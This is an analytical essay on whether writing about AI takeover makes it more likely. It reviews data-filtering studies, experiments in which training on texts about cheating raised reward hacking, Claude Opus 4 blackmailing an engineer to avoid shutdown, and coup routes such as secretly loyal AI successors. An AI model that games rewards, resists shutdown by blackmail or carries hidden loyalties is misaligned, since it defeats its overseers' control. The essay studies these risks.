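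The models did not work out the withheld facts by reasoning. This is weak evidence about whether a highly capable AI would, because these models were very small by current standards and poor at reasoning. They had 6.9 billion parameters, and training stopped once the unfiltered version scored about 50% on an exam where guessing earns 25%.

The same study also found that filtered models used the missing information when researchers put it in front of them, as a search tool would for an AI agent. Other safeguards helped against this, but none of those tested withstood an attack that combined further training with supplied text. This kind of filter deliberately creates a gap between the two thresholds by raising the devising threshold while hardly changing the execution threshold, so a page on the open web helps a filtered model more than an unfiltered one.

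A forum writer who proposed a similar filter for hacking techniques expected this to matter less. To use the missing knowledge, a filtered system would have to learn it from the internet while working, or reinvent it without knowing what defences people had built. The writer thought both abilities would arrive later than other dangers from misaligned AI. Agents now routinely search the web, so the prediction about learning from the internet now looks wrong. The point about defences has held up better, because which ones people have built is again a matter of fact.

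Researchers have only partly tested the original proposal to remove writing about alignment. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) measured the behavior of a model trained on data without discussion of AI misalignment. It is still unknown whether such a filter would also keep a model ignorant of its developers' countermeasures, which was the purpose of the proposal. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which filtered individual words and fragments rather than whole documents, says its results "likely extend" to text on alignment and evaluation, including information about staged tests and the monitoring of a model's written reasoning. It also notes that filtering is hard to get right for information with both good and bad uses, and describes a scenario in which a developer gives the public a filtered model and trusted users a complete one.

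Developers can run such filters in practice. Anthropic has described scoring every document in a model's pretraining data for harmfulness, removing those above a threshold and retraining the model from scratch. It tried six methods of detecting text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), filtering can be a powerful way to control what models can do, but experiments with it are expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. A filter must also work in all the languages of the internet.

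### An author's silence and a developer's filter

Not publishing a strategy keeps it from every AI, including those that search the web and those whose developers don't filter their training data. But it also keeps the strategy from people who might have defended against it, and a writer can withhold only their own text. A developer's filter leaves the text available to people and can remove thousands of authors' work from training data at once, including work published years ago. However, it covers only that developer's models, and the developer has to apply it again to each new one.

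Filtering a document out of the training data also doesn't stop an AI from finding it through search. A developer can block particular pages while its agents work, but somebody may have copied or summarised the text elsewhere. As a compromise, some writers on alignment already include a unique marker, known as a canary string, so that developers can find the document and leave it out of training. The marker is easy to add and the text stays public. But this relies on authors remembering to include the marker and on developers choosing to look for it, and an AI can still read the page during a task.

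Defenders and the public need general ideas about takeover strategies too, and a capable AI will probably reach them unaided, so withholding them from publication does more harm than filtering them out of pretraining data. Filtering might also gain some time with systems near human level. Particular facts about safeguards are much easier to keep secret, because usually one company holds them and few people outside it need them. But the greatest risk to these facts is often inside the company, where AI agents may have access to the documents that describe them. Withholding publication and filtering pretraining data don't protect against that access.

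Removing text can also remove something useful. *Alignment Pretraining* reports that adding documents about well-behaved AIs improved models' behaviour more than filtering out discussion of misbehaving ones. In an online discussion of the paper, a commenter suggested that filtering alone might backfire. A model that had never read about reward hacking would probably try it less often during training, but if it stumbled on a hack anyway, it would lack the background to understand what it had done. The commenter expected this to make the model more likely to become misaligned and less likely to correct itself.

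## Does writing about takeover make an AI more likely to attempt it?

Some people worry that writing about takeover could point an AI towards something it could have thought of but would not have done. This is an attention hazard, an information hazard in which the harm comes from pointing to an idea that was already available. Similarly, a bank clerk may know a dozen ways to steal from the till and use none of them, but she might be more tempted to steal if everyone around her assumed that clerks do.

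### Ability and propensity

The "devise it anyway" argument is about ability, and it assumes that the AI already wants power. It doesn't address propensity, meaning how likely a system is to attempt something. Two equally capable AIs could devise the same plan, yet one might attempt a takeover at one opportunity in ten and the other at one in ten thousand. Even a superintelligence that learned no new plan from a published story might become slightly more inclined to act because of it, and its ability would make that inclination more dangerous.

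A defender could reply that a capable AI will devise the motive as well, since almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and avoid being shut down. In one online discussion, a commenter expected that even an AI trained without any stories of deceptive machines would rediscover deception as it became superhuman. Someone replied that an AI will eventually learn that deception exists, but training it on text in which AIs deceive people might make it more likely to deceive people itself.

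Who is right probably depends on where an AI's motives come from. An AI that pursues a fixed goal and reasons carefully about how to reach it can work out that power is useful without reading stories about takeover. Today's language models fit that description less well. They learn from every sort of text, including text about AIs, before developers train them to answer as assistants. In a situation that this later training didn't cover, a model may fall back on whatever AIs usually do in those texts.

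### Documents in which Claude cheats

*Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, a January 2025 Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, tested this idea. The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of invented documents, one in which Claude always games the scoring of its tasks when it can and one in which it never does. Both sets discuss this behaviour in general terms without demonstrating it. The researchers continued training several pretrained models on one set or the other, then gave them slightly leading requests, such as writing a persuasive review of a phone. Another model judged whether the review exaggerated the phone's features or left out reported problems.

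Any competent language model can exaggerate in a phone review, so a change in how often it does so reflects its inclination rather than its ability. In the largest model, the rate of gaming rose from 4.7% to 9.1% after training on the documents about cheating, and fell to 3.5% after training on the opposite documents. In a version of Claude Haiku, a smaller commercial model, it rose from 4.1% to 7.2% or fell to 2.9%, depending on the documents. The models' written reasoning changed more. The largest model reasoned about maximising its score in 0.5% of responses before training on the documents about cheating and in 7.3% afterwards. This increase was greater in larger models. One model gamed its tasks no more than before, and the researchers don't know why.

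They also gave the Haiku models programming puzzles along with the code that graded the answers. Comments in that code pointed out a flaw that let a program replace its own test. Models trained on the documents about cheating tried to exploit the flaw in 0.09% of cases, against 0.02% for models that had not seen the documents. Every model had read the comments, so here too the documents mainly affected whether a model would use the flaw.

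After later training similar to the training Anthropic gives its products, attempts to replace the test fell to zero or nearly zero. Deceptive behaviour also returned to normal, except that in one version deceptive reasoning stayed at 1.5% instead of 0.1%. Slight increases in gaming remained after every version of the later training, though some may be due to chance.

A further experiment gives more reason for concern. The researchers first trained models until they hardly ever reasoned about their score, whatever documents they had learned from. They then rewarded the models for gaming tasks in a simple environment. All the models gamed more, but those trained earlier on the documents about cheating reasoned about their score much more than the others. The documents still affected what the models learned from new rewards, even after the effect had stopped showing in their behaviour.

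Hu and colleagues call their work preliminary and see no immediate safety concern for current models. They placed all the documents at the end of pretraining, which made them far more prominent than they would be on the open web. Most of the change came from 59 million tokens, or roughly 440 books of 100,000 words each. The documents about cheating also included claims that exploiting flaws is the best way to earn reward, so the models may have learned that cheating earns reward, which is different from learning that AIs cheat.

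### Pretraining with more or less text about AI

Cameron Tice and colleagues, in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained their models from scratch to vary what the models learned about AI from the beginning. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and learned from about 550 billion tokens. One learned from ordinary web text. For another, the researchers removed text about AI, which made up 9.3% of the main pretraining data. The rest learned from ordinary text plus invented documents about AIs in high-stakes situations. The AIs behaved badly in some models' documents and well in others'. When the researchers added these documents throughout training, the documents made up about 1% of the total.

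The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each offering one acceptable action and one that served the AI's own power, survival or aims. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the scenarios from published material on AI risk, including *AI 2027*. In that story, an AI called Agent-4 has to design its successor and wants it to be loyal to Agent-4. In the matching scenario, the model is designing its own successor. It can make the successor share its developers' goals, or appear to comply while making it loyal to the model's own values.

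For 2,671 of the questions, the researchers generated thousands of training documents about similar situations. They generated none for the other 1,503, which came from textbooks, to check whether any effect spread to new situations. The table gives the percentage of questions on which each model chose the bad action. The models in the last column had also received further training as assistants and an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless.

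| Text about AI in the training data | Questions with matching documents | Questions without | Questions with matching documents, after later training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 44.7 | 39.6 | 33.5 |
| Text about AI removed | 30.9 | 21.7 | 27.7 |
| Misbehaving AIs added throughout | 50.8 | 40.1 | 20.9 |
| Misbehaving AIs added only in the last tenth or so | 67.2 | 59.8 | 42.3 |
| Misbehaving AIs added only at the very end | 73.5 | 67.9 | 42.6 |
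| Well-behaved AIs added throughout | 9.2 | 5.9 | 9.3 |

Guessing would give 50%, so the ordinary model only slightly preferred the good action. Removing text about AI lowered the score by about 14 points, which suggests that existing writing about AI, taken together, does some harm. However, the filter also removed neutral and friendly discussion of AI, so we can't attribute the whole drop to takeover stories.

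Adding text about misbehaving AIs throughout training raised the score by six points on the questions with matching documents and hardly at all on the others. The text about well-behaved AIs had a much larger effect, which extended to the other questions. After later training, the model given the text about misbehaving AIs throughout chose the bad action less often than the ordinary model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a model with many early examples of bad behaviour may be easier to train out of that behaviour.

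The same kind of text did much more harm when it was added near the end of pretraining, and that harm survived later training, at 42% against 34% for the ordinary model. Text from the open web is normally scattered through the pretraining data, so the models with documents added throughout are probably the better guide to the effect of publishing. That is mostly good news for people who write takeover stories. A developer that saved recent writing on AI risk for the final stage of training might see worse results, though even the late additions amounted to about 500 million tokens, or nearly 4,000 books.

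The test only measures which of two options a model picks. These models were far too weak to act on their choices, and the researchers trained only one model of each kind, so they couldn't measure how much the results vary by chance. The models' later training was also simpler than what leading companies do, with no reinforcement learning on tasks, for example. In a separate experiment, the text about well-behaved AIs didn't prevent models from becoming broadly misaligned after narrow training on bad behaviour.

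The added documents also resembled the questions closely, with about 2,800 documents per question. Ordinary fiction featuring kind AIs helped much less. The researchers suggest this may be because most of a story is about other characters, plot and scenery. If so, a takeover novel may influence a model less than a plain essay arguing that AIs will seize power, but the researchers tested only friendly stories.

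### Blackmail and science fiction

There is also evidence from much larger models. In one Anthropic test, a model learns that engineers are about to shut it down and finds compromising information about one of them. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of trials.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trace most of this to pretraining. Anthropic's later training at the time consisted mainly of conversations and hardly covered models using software tools. The researchers think the model treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and acted as it expected an AI in such a story to act. They write that it most likely learned those expectations from science fiction. As evidence, they report that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more in a similar scenario when the AI in it had a name other than Claude.

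They also tried to change the expectations by training a model on invented stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. The rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. The models that started out better behaved were still better behaved than the others after reinforcement learning.

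According to *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"*, Anthropic has also made the stronger claim that the behaviour comes mainly from "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation." This is plausible, but the experiments show only that good stories reduced the blackmail, and a remedy can work without removing the cause. To test the stronger claim, Anthropic would have to train a model without the science fiction and see whether it still resorted to blackmail.

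A model may also learn self-preservation from stories about people. In an earlier study, researchers estimated which training texts had most influenced a model's statement that it would rather keep running. The most influential was a script featuring HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. The next was a passage about a man dying of thirst in front of a snake. Removing all fiction about AI from the training data would still leave many stories about characters who want to stay alive.

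Anthropic's results also complicate the argument that no small group of authors can write enough to matter. Kutasov and colleagues cut misbehaviour in such tests from 22% to about 1% with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude gave thoughtful advice on ethical dilemmas. That is about a twentieth of the amount of text that produced most of the change in the experiment with documents about cheating. The two experiments differ too much to compare strictly, but they suggest that the type of text and its place in training can matter as much as its quantity. However, people who write online can't choose where in a model's training their text appears.

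Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has resorted to blackmail in that test. This is limited evidence, though, because Anthropic also found that a model trained on similar scenarios still misbehaved in unfamiliar ones. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes four more failures in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. Later training seems to work best on the kinds of misbehaviour that developers have thought to look for.

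### Changing the training or changing what people write

Alex Turner, a research scientist at Google DeepMind who speaks only for himself, wrote *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI*. After a reader worried that people would use it to blame those who warn about AI, he added a notice headed "Intervene on AI training, not on human conversations". He doesn't think pessimists about AI should stop sharing their opinions, and he doubts self-censorship would make a noticeable difference among the trillions of other tokens in the training data. Daniel Kokotajlo, whose group wrote *AI 2027*, thanked him for the notice.

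Turner was more guarded in the discussion that led to the notice. He said that whether people should have written such texts was an empirical question. If the effect is strong and most developers do nothing about it, public discussion will do some harm, though he guesses that AI risk is worth talking about. He also thinks that much of the speculation about doom is misleading and of low quality, and that, for reasons unrelated to training data, the world would have been better off without it.

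One commenter argued that writing about dangerous AI could have been a mistake only in the odd case where all human writing is safe to train on except the parts about dangerous AIs. If the writing has no effect on models, it does no harm. If human writing in general can make AIs misaligned, people need to discuss the danger so that developers know to clean their data. Even in the odd case, the commenter said, it is too late, because *2001: A Space Odyssey* already exists. This argument depends on training data being either clean or contaminated. The experiments suggest that the degree of contamination matters too, so one more film could in principle make things slightly worse.

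Yudkowsky and Soares also hold developers responsible, and blame xAI rather than the public for Grok's "MechaHitler" episode. In the FAQ of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they write that an ordinary hot water heater can't listen to people worrying about its safety and explode.

That may settle who is to blame, but someone deciding whether to publish also needs to know what will happen if they do. Yudkowsky and Soares argue more persuasively that an AI that goes wrong so easily could never have been safely scaled up to superintelligence. If these posts hadn't set it off, something else probably would have. Publishing might then hasten the failure without being its underlying cause. That is a smaller harm, but it still matters if developers would have used the extra time to fix the design.

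Grok's case also suggests giving fictional AI villains invented names, as *AI 2027* did with Agent-4. The posts named Grok, and Hu and colleagues' documents named Claude. A model may connect a story more readily with itself when the villain shares its name. Nobody has directly compared villains that share the model's name with villains that don't, but writers lose little by inventing a name.

### The effect of a single strategy

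None of these experiments tested whether writing about one detailed takeover strategy makes an AI more likely to attempt it. Hu and colleagues studied a broad tendency to cheat, and Tice and colleagues studied many kinds of bad behaviour at once. Both used far more text than any author would write about one plan. Kutasov and colleagues mostly tried to make models behave better.

The closest thing to a real case comes from an early version of Anthropic's Claude 4. Anthropic had published a study in which it told a model that a fictional chicken producer, Jones Foods, was involved in its training. The early Claude 4 sometimes referred to Jones Foods as if the company had been involved in training it too. So a published scenario can resurface in a later model's behaviour. But the model's confusion about its circumstances doesn't tell us whether it was more likely to copy the behaviour that the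 study described.

*Consider keeping your threat models private* calls for experiments on obscure threats that a model might not already know about. If a model attempted such a threat more often after training on text about it, the reason might be that it had just learned the idea, not that it had become more inclined to act on it. To measure propensity alone, researchers should choose a strategy that the model can already describe when asked for ways to reach the goal. They could train one copy on a detailed account of the strategy and another on a text of the same length about something else, then put both in simulated situations where the strategy would work and count how often each tried it.

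Small effects would take many trials to detect. In the earlier calculation with invented numbers, a rise in the chance of an attempt from 10% to 10.5% added more risk than a small window did. Researchers would need nearly 60,000 trials with each copy to detect a rise of that size reliably.

To test whether writing about takeover makes an AI more likely to attempt it, researchers would have to count attempts at every strategy. Suppose an AI attempts a takeover at 10% of its opportunities, divided equally among five strategies, so that it tries each one 2% of the time. After reading a detailed account of one strategy, it tries that one 6% of the time and each of the others 1% of the time. The published strategy has become three times as common, but the AI still attempts a takeover 10% of the time. Publishing would then have increased the danger only if the published strategy was more likely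 to succeed than the ones it replaced.

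## Does the argument hold when the adversary is human?

People read published takeover strategies too. Some of those readers run AI companies or command soldiers, and a few belong to groups that want to kill as many people as they can. The "devise it anyway" argument is much less reassuring about them than about a superintelligence, because most of its premises are not true of people.

### Why people need the text more

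The best case for premise 2, that anyone able to carry out a strategy would have thought of it unaided, relied on the AI being a better strategist than every writer it might read, which no person is. An ordinary burglar can learn a trick in an afternoon that took a locksmith years to discover, and the same is true of fraud, propaganda and probably coups. Most people could not have devised most of the strategies they have the means to use.

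Premise 3, that finding a strategy takes very little effort, fails for human adversaries because they can investigate only a few options. Suppose a small group has 50 possible ways to harm its enemies, one of them far better than the rest, and has time to investigate five. If it picks five at random, it has a 10% chance of including the best one. If its enemies' experts publish their top three worries and the best option is among them, the group can investigate all three and find it. An AI running thousands of copies of itself could investigate all 50 and would gain almost nothing from the list. A human group can't easily add staff, since any recruit might go to the police.

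Premise 4, that reading doesn't change a reader's willingness to act, is probably the premise least true of people. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gives an example in *The Adolescence of Technology*. Serial killers were very common in the 1970s and 1980s, he writes, and new ones often copied famous ones. Mass shootings then became more common and serial killing less so, although no new technology explains the change. New knowledge can't explain it either, because anyone with a gun in 1975 could have thought of firing into a crowd. Amodei concludes that murderers copy whatever is currently "popular". He gives no figures, and police may also have become better at catching murderers before they kill again, but the pattern is hard to explain if people choose among all the methods they know.

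Premise 1, that a strategy is dangerous only if the person who has it can carry it out, holds for someone acting alone. In a group, however, a reader can pass the strategy on to someone who has the means.

### Data, ideas and attention

Much of the vocabulary on this subject comes from *Information Hazards*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011). He classified the harms that true information can do, partly by the form the information takes, and three of his types matter most here.

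A *data hazard* comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint for a thermonuclear weapon. An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details. Bostrom's example is the idea of using a fission reaction to make a bomb, which may be all the guidance a well-prepared developer needs. Even a demonstration that something is possible can help other people, because they learn that their own attempt could succeed.

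Drawing attention to an idea that is already public can still create an *attention hazard* because, as Bostrom reasons, an adversary has countless ways to do harm and faces a "vast search task" in choosing among them. If a country's experts talk mainly about defending against viruses, an adversary may conclude that viruses are a more promising weapon than explosives or chemicals. The better the experts identify their side's worst weaknesses, the more useful their conclusions are to an enemy.

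The "devise it anyway" argument addresses only the worry about ideas, and only for readers who are good at coming up with them. The related claim that a strategy is already public addresses the worry about both ideas and data. Neither applies to a person who could have found the idea in a library but never looked. Bostrom calls it a mistake to suppose that an idea in the public domain can do no further harm, because each new discussion makes it more prominent.

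Two of his lesser types of hazard apply to fiction. A *template hazard* arises when people imitate a bad role model, as Amodei's murderers seem to do. An *evocation hazard* arises when a vivid description triggers a state of mind that a dry account would not. A novel about a general who seizes a country with an army of robots could therefore affect some readers more than a technical report on the same plan, even if the report contains far more information.

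Trying to hide an idea can also backfire. An adversary who notices the attempt may infer that the idea is valuable, and people often want to read whatever a government tries to ban. Bostrom mentions Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. He doesn't estimate how common or serious any of these harms are, so his typology only lists harms to look for.

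### What al-Zawahiri wrote in 1999

The best historical evidence of an attention hazard comes from a stolen computer. In late 2001 Alan Cullison, a *Wall Street Journal* reporter covering the war in Afghanistan, bought two used computers for $1,100 to replace a broken laptop. According to his 2004 article in *The Atlantic*, as quoted by ArtsJournal (2004), somebody had stolen them from al-Qaeda's central office in Kabul the night before the city fell. Ayman al-Zawahiri, Osama bin Laden's deputy, had been the desktop's main user. According to Fox News' *Computer Reveals Al Qaeda Files*, the *Journal* reported that US officials had confirmed the files were authentic.

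One of the files was a message of 15 April 1999 from al-Zawahiri to Muhammad Atef, who led al-Qaeda's military committee. Al-Zawahiri had been reading a book about chemical and biological weapons. He wrote that the enemy had been thinking about these weapons since before the First World War, but "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy had done this by repeatedly voicing the fear that people could make them simply, from materials that were easy to get. *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*, published by the Combating Terrorism Center at the US Military Academy, reproduces the passage from Cullison's article.

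Al-Zawahiri is describing what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. The weapons were no secret, since armies had used poison gas on a huge scale in the First World War and he was learning about them from a book. He was also a trained surgeon, and his organisation was looking for ways to kill large numbers of people. If he could overlook an idea until his enemies pointed to it, then "anyone who could use it would already have thought of it" is a poor rule for people.

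Al-Qaeda made little progress with the idea. The programme began in May 1999 with a budget of $2,000 to $4,000 and the code name "Yogurt". Al-Zawahiri thought that finding a specialist would be the fastest, safest and cheapest approach, and the group recruited a Pakistani microbiologist, Abdur Rauf Ahmed. He failed to obtain a dangerous strain of anthrax and complained about money, and al-Zawahiri dropped him in 2000. His successor, Yazid Sufaat, had a bachelor's degree and was a former captain in the Malaysian army's medical corps. Sufaat worked at a laboratory in Kandahar until the US-led invasion forced al-Qaeda to abandon it. He then tried to restart the work in Indonesia, but the microbiologist he approached there refused to help. The Malaysian authorities arrested Sufaat in December 2001.

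A US government commission concluded in 2005 that the programme was further ahead than intelligence agencies had first thought, but the Combating Terrorism Center describes no finished weapon. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which had far more money and better equipment, also failed with anthrax when it released a harmless vaccine strain from a Tokyo rooftop in 1993.

The warnings that caught al-Zawahiri's attention were misleading. They exaggerated how easy these weapons are to make, which made the weapons look more attractive than they were. In this case, that probably hurt al-Qaeda. It was going to attack the United States with or without anthrax, and the warnings led it to divert some money and effort into a project that failed. With a better microbiologist and a few more years, the project might have succeeded.

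### Whether the warnings really started it

It is also uncertain how much the warnings mattered. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, dated al-Qaeda's interest in such weapons to Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 sarin nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway. Harmouch (2026) attributes al-Qaeda's work on them to a longstanding ambition, and notes that bin Laden called acquiring them a religious duty. He said so in 1998, the year before the message to Atef. The Combating Terrorism Center adds that al-Qaeda's formal structure, which dates from the early 1990s, included a committee on weapons of mass destruction.

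Al-Zawahiri therefore can't have meant that nobody in al-Qaeda had ever considered such weapons. He may have meant biological weapons specifically, or he may have been overstating the point to persuade Atef. The Combating Terrorism Center suggests that he was thinking of William Cohen, the US secretary of defense, who held up a five-pound bag of sugar on television in November 1997. Cohen said that the same amount of anthrax, spread over Washington, would kill half the city's population. A photograph of Cohen holding the bag allegedly turned up in Afghanistan.

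These accounts support the view that obvious ideas reach determined people anyway. If Cohen had never picked up the sugar, al-Qaeda would still have known about Tokyo, which no government could have kept out of the news. But in both Tenet's account and al-Zawahiri's, al-Qaeda got the idea by noticing what somebody else had done or feared, not by thinking hard about its goals, and that matters for the "devise it anyway" argument. So any one warning has little effect when there are many others, but the first may have a large one.

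### Few capable adversaries or many weak ones

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) treats this disagreement as a question about who the adversaries are. If you expect a few highly sophisticated bad actors, it argues, you can share an easily discovered hazard widely, because they probably know it already or will rediscover it, and good actors may benefit. If you expect large numbers of unsophisticated ones, even an easily discovered idea can be risky to publish, because many of them would never think of it on their own.

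Suppose everyone able and willing to try a strategy does so once they learn of it. Publication then adds a number of attempts equal to the number of such people multiplied by the increase in the share of them who know about the strategy.

| Adversaries | Number | Would think of it alone | Would know once published | Extra attempts | Chance each succeeds | Extra successes expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
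| A few governments | 5 | 90% | 100% | 0.5 | 20% | 0.1 |
| Many amateurs | 1,000 | 2% | 30% | 280 | 0.1% | 0.28 |

Each amateur is 200 times less likely to succeed than a government, yet in this example publishing to the amateurs does nearly three times as much harm. If each amateur's chance of success were 0.01%, as the history of anthrax may suggest, the expected harm from amateurs would fall to 0.028, and publishing to the governments would do more harm. The answer therefore depends on whether weak adversaries have a small chance of success or almost none.

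Lewis and colleagues point out that the number of people who could act on dangerous information varies greatly by field. Only a state or something like one can build a nuclear weapon, however good the instructions, while a single person could exploit a flaw in banking software. They also think that when a project needs several pieces of information, the one that is hardest to discover is the most dangerous to publish.

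A dispute over mousepox shows why it matters who would find an idea obvious. In 2001, Australian researchers looking for a way to control mice altered the mousepox virus and found that it killed vaccinated mice. Many people feared that somebody could do the same to smallpox. Another group at the same institution replied that the result had been predictable. It may have been predictable to the few scientists who worked on such viruses. That would be good evidence that a hostile government with its own virologists already knew, but almost no evidence that anyone else did.

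Lewis and colleagues also supply an awkward exception to the rule about sophisticated adversaries. When the Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan took this as a sign that they considered the weapons useful, and it developed and used its own in the Second World War. Japan's capable scientists already knew that disease kills soldiers, but they learned from the ban that other governments took the weapons seriously. Even an adversary who can think of every option has to decide which ones to fund, and other people's fears are evidence about which are worth funding.

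Imagination and skill tend to go together, which also supports the case that obvious ideas reach determined people. A group that can't think of a plan is often too weak to carry it out, as al-Qaeda was. Amodei makes a similar point about motive, since people able to release a plague usually have a doctorate, a career and a great deal to lose. While these patterns hold, the many amateurs in the table are very unlikely to succeed, and publishing to them does little harm. The patterns may not hold if AI systems start to supply the skill, because the idea may then be the only thing a malicious person still lacks.

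### Seizing power with an AI

A person gains little from reading how a misaligned AI could take over, because carrying out the plan requires being that AI or controlling one that would do it on command.

Other plans need a person in charge. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes how one person or a small group could use AI to take over a state, including an established democracy. According to the report, even a dictator today relies on soldiers, officials and workers who may refuse orders, and AI could remove that check. The most likely plotters it identifies are leaders of the most advanced AI projects, heads of state and military officials. They could replace human staff with AI systems loyal only to them, have AI systems built with a secret loyalty that would go undetected in safety tests and emerge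 later, or keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them for weapons design, hacking and strategy.

| Plan | Who could carry it out | What a person might gain by reading it |
|---|---|---|
| An AI hides its aims and spreads to other computers until it is too strong to stop | A misaligned AI | Very little |
| A ruler replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey the ruler alone | A head of state or senior commander | Little, since rulers have always wanted obedient forces |
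| A company head has AI systems build a secret loyalty into their successors | The head of a leading AI company | Perhaps the idea, and the news that experts think it could work |
| A small group reserves the most capable systems for itself | Company heads or senior officials | Mostly a reason to act early |

The obvious takeover plans are easy to think of because their first steps serve ordinary interests, so people can take those steps without having read a published strategy. Forethought notes that heads of state and AI executives have reasons to want obedient systems even if they don't intend to seize power later. In one of its scenarios, a company trains an engineering AI to follow any legal instruction because further ethical limits would slow the work. In another, an army rushes to buy robots without deciding whether they should obey the law or the president when the two conflict.

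Secret loyalty is a better example of a strategy that a plotter would not devise alone. A president with no technical background would be unlikely to think of having one generation of AI systems pass a hidden loyalty on to the next. The head of an AI company might, and could also have read the published experiments in which researchers gave models hidden goals that affected their behavior only in certain conditions. The idea was available to that person before Forethought wrote about it, so any harm would come mainly from drawing attention to it.

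All three routes require AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking, and the first two also require governments or armies to have installed it. Nobody could have carried out the whole plan when the report appeared in April 2025. The plan was therefore published years before anyone could use it, and in that time a plotter could make the early choices and other people could learn to watch for them.

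The most serious difficulty for this kind of writing concerns premise 4. Forethought observes that leaders might contemplate seizing power only if someone presents them with a clear opportunity, and argues that safeguards could stop such opportunities from arising. But describing an opportunity carefully may also make it clear. An AI company's chief executive who has never imagined ruling a country might react to such a report with horror, or might begin to consider it. The executive might also start to worry that a rival is considering it, and take the same first steps for a reason that seems more respectable.

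The report's summary doesn't mention this risk, but its recommendations amount to a defence of publishing. The safeguards it proposes, such as audits for hidden loyalties and rules about whom military AI obeys, need the agreement of many people. Forethought hopes that a broad consensus now would let powerful actors keep each other in check, and nobody can build one in secret. The question is whether publishing helps those people defend against a takeover more than it helps a plotter carry one out.

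### What authors hold back

In his essay, Amodei leaves out the practical details of making biological weapons, for reasons he thinks need no explaining. He adds in a footnote that transparency laws shouldn't force companies to disclose the specific steps they are blocking. He is more forthcoming about how a government or company could use AI to seize or keep power, and lists four tools: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice. The actors that worry him most are, in order, the Chinese Communist Party, democracies with advanced AI, undemocratic countries with large data centres, and AI companies.

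In Bostrom's terms, though, the difference is smaller than it looks. Amodei withholds data about biological weapons, but he freely discusses ideas and draws attention to them. He writes that biology worries him most, because the potential for destruction is so large and defence is so difficult, and he describes a hypothetical kind of organism that scientists warned about in 2024. This is very close to Bostrom's example of experts signalling which weapon is the most promising. Amodei's account of seizing power also stays at the level of ideas. It contains no instructions that a general could follow, and it probably couldn't, since the details would depend on the country, its army and its laws.

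Announcing a danger while withholding the data can itself do harm. In 2013, according to Lewis and colleagues, researchers reported a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins could not neutralise, and withheld its genetic sequence so that nobody could copy it. When other laboratories later obtained samples, they found that an existing antitoxin did work. The announcement had drawn attention to the toxin, and the secrecy made it harder to discover that the danger was overstated. This matters because, as al-Qaeda's experience with anthrax suggests, a threat that sounds easier or deadlier than it is will also attract people who want to use it.

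Amodei has a good reason to worry about different people in the two cases, though he gives it for another purpose. He writes in a footnote that if destruction is easier to cause than to prevent, actors with little power can cause it, so the danger comes from how many of them there are. Seizing power requires enough strength to overcome everyone else, so the danger comes from the few who are already strong or closest to AI. Combined with the rule from Lewis and colleagues, this supports his practice. Instructions for a weapon could help many weak people, while an outline of how to take over a country is useful only to a few strong ones, who have advisers and will probably think of it themselves.

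The argument works well for the first actor on his list, the Chinese government. It already runs a surveillance state with the help of AI, as he says, and learns nothing from hearing that surveillance helps a government stay in power. He also expects the strongest actors to get better strategies than his from their own AI systems, which would probably develop many he hasn't thought of.

The argument works less well for AI companies, the last actor on the list. Amodei, who runs one, writes that they could use their products to "brainwash" their enormous numbers of users, and admits that this is awkward for him to say. The heads of AI companies are few and sophisticated, but most are experts in technology or business and may not have thought much about overthrowing governments. The Japanese case suggests that even a sophisticated reader can learn from what other people fear.

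Biologists have a partial solution that writers on coups lack. Lewis and colleagues suggest checking who has access to hazardous information, or writing in technical language that professionals can follow and most would-be terrorists can't. These methods work when the people who need the warning aren't the ones who might misuse it. But the executives and officials who could stage a coup with AI are also among the people who would have to approve the safeguards against one, so a warning written for them would also reach any plotters among them.

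## What changes when a person can ask a capable AI?

A person who wants to take over can get ideas, labour or both from a capable AI, so they no longer depend on their own imagination. This is dangerous even if the AI is not misaligned, because it only has to do what the person asks.

Most people couldn't invent the strategies they could carry out, but an AI could do it for them. Al-Zawahiri overlooked a weapon until his enemies talked about it, whereas someone with a willing AI could describe a goal and ask for the best ways to reach it. If the AI is good enough, premise 2 (that whoever can carry out a strategy would have come up with it unaided) is true of the person and the AI together, even though it is false of the person alone.

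### When the AI will plan and when it won't

How much a published takeover strategy helps a person depends on what the AI will do for them. If the AI will write a plan, withholding the strategy protects less, because the person can ask for one. If the AI refuses to plan but helps with separate steps, the strategy becomes more valuable, because it supplies the missing plan.

In the earlier example of a thousand amateurs, 20 would think of a strategy alone and 300 would know it once somebody published it. Suppose that 250 would get it from an AI willing to plan, and that an AI's help with the steps raises each person's chance of success from 0.1% to 1%. All these figures are invented.

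| What the AI does | Know the strategy if nobody publishes it | Know it once published | Chance each succeeds | Successes added by publishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or there is no AI | 20 | 300 | 0.1% | 0.28 |
| Plans and helps with the steps | 250 | 300 | 1% | 0.5 |
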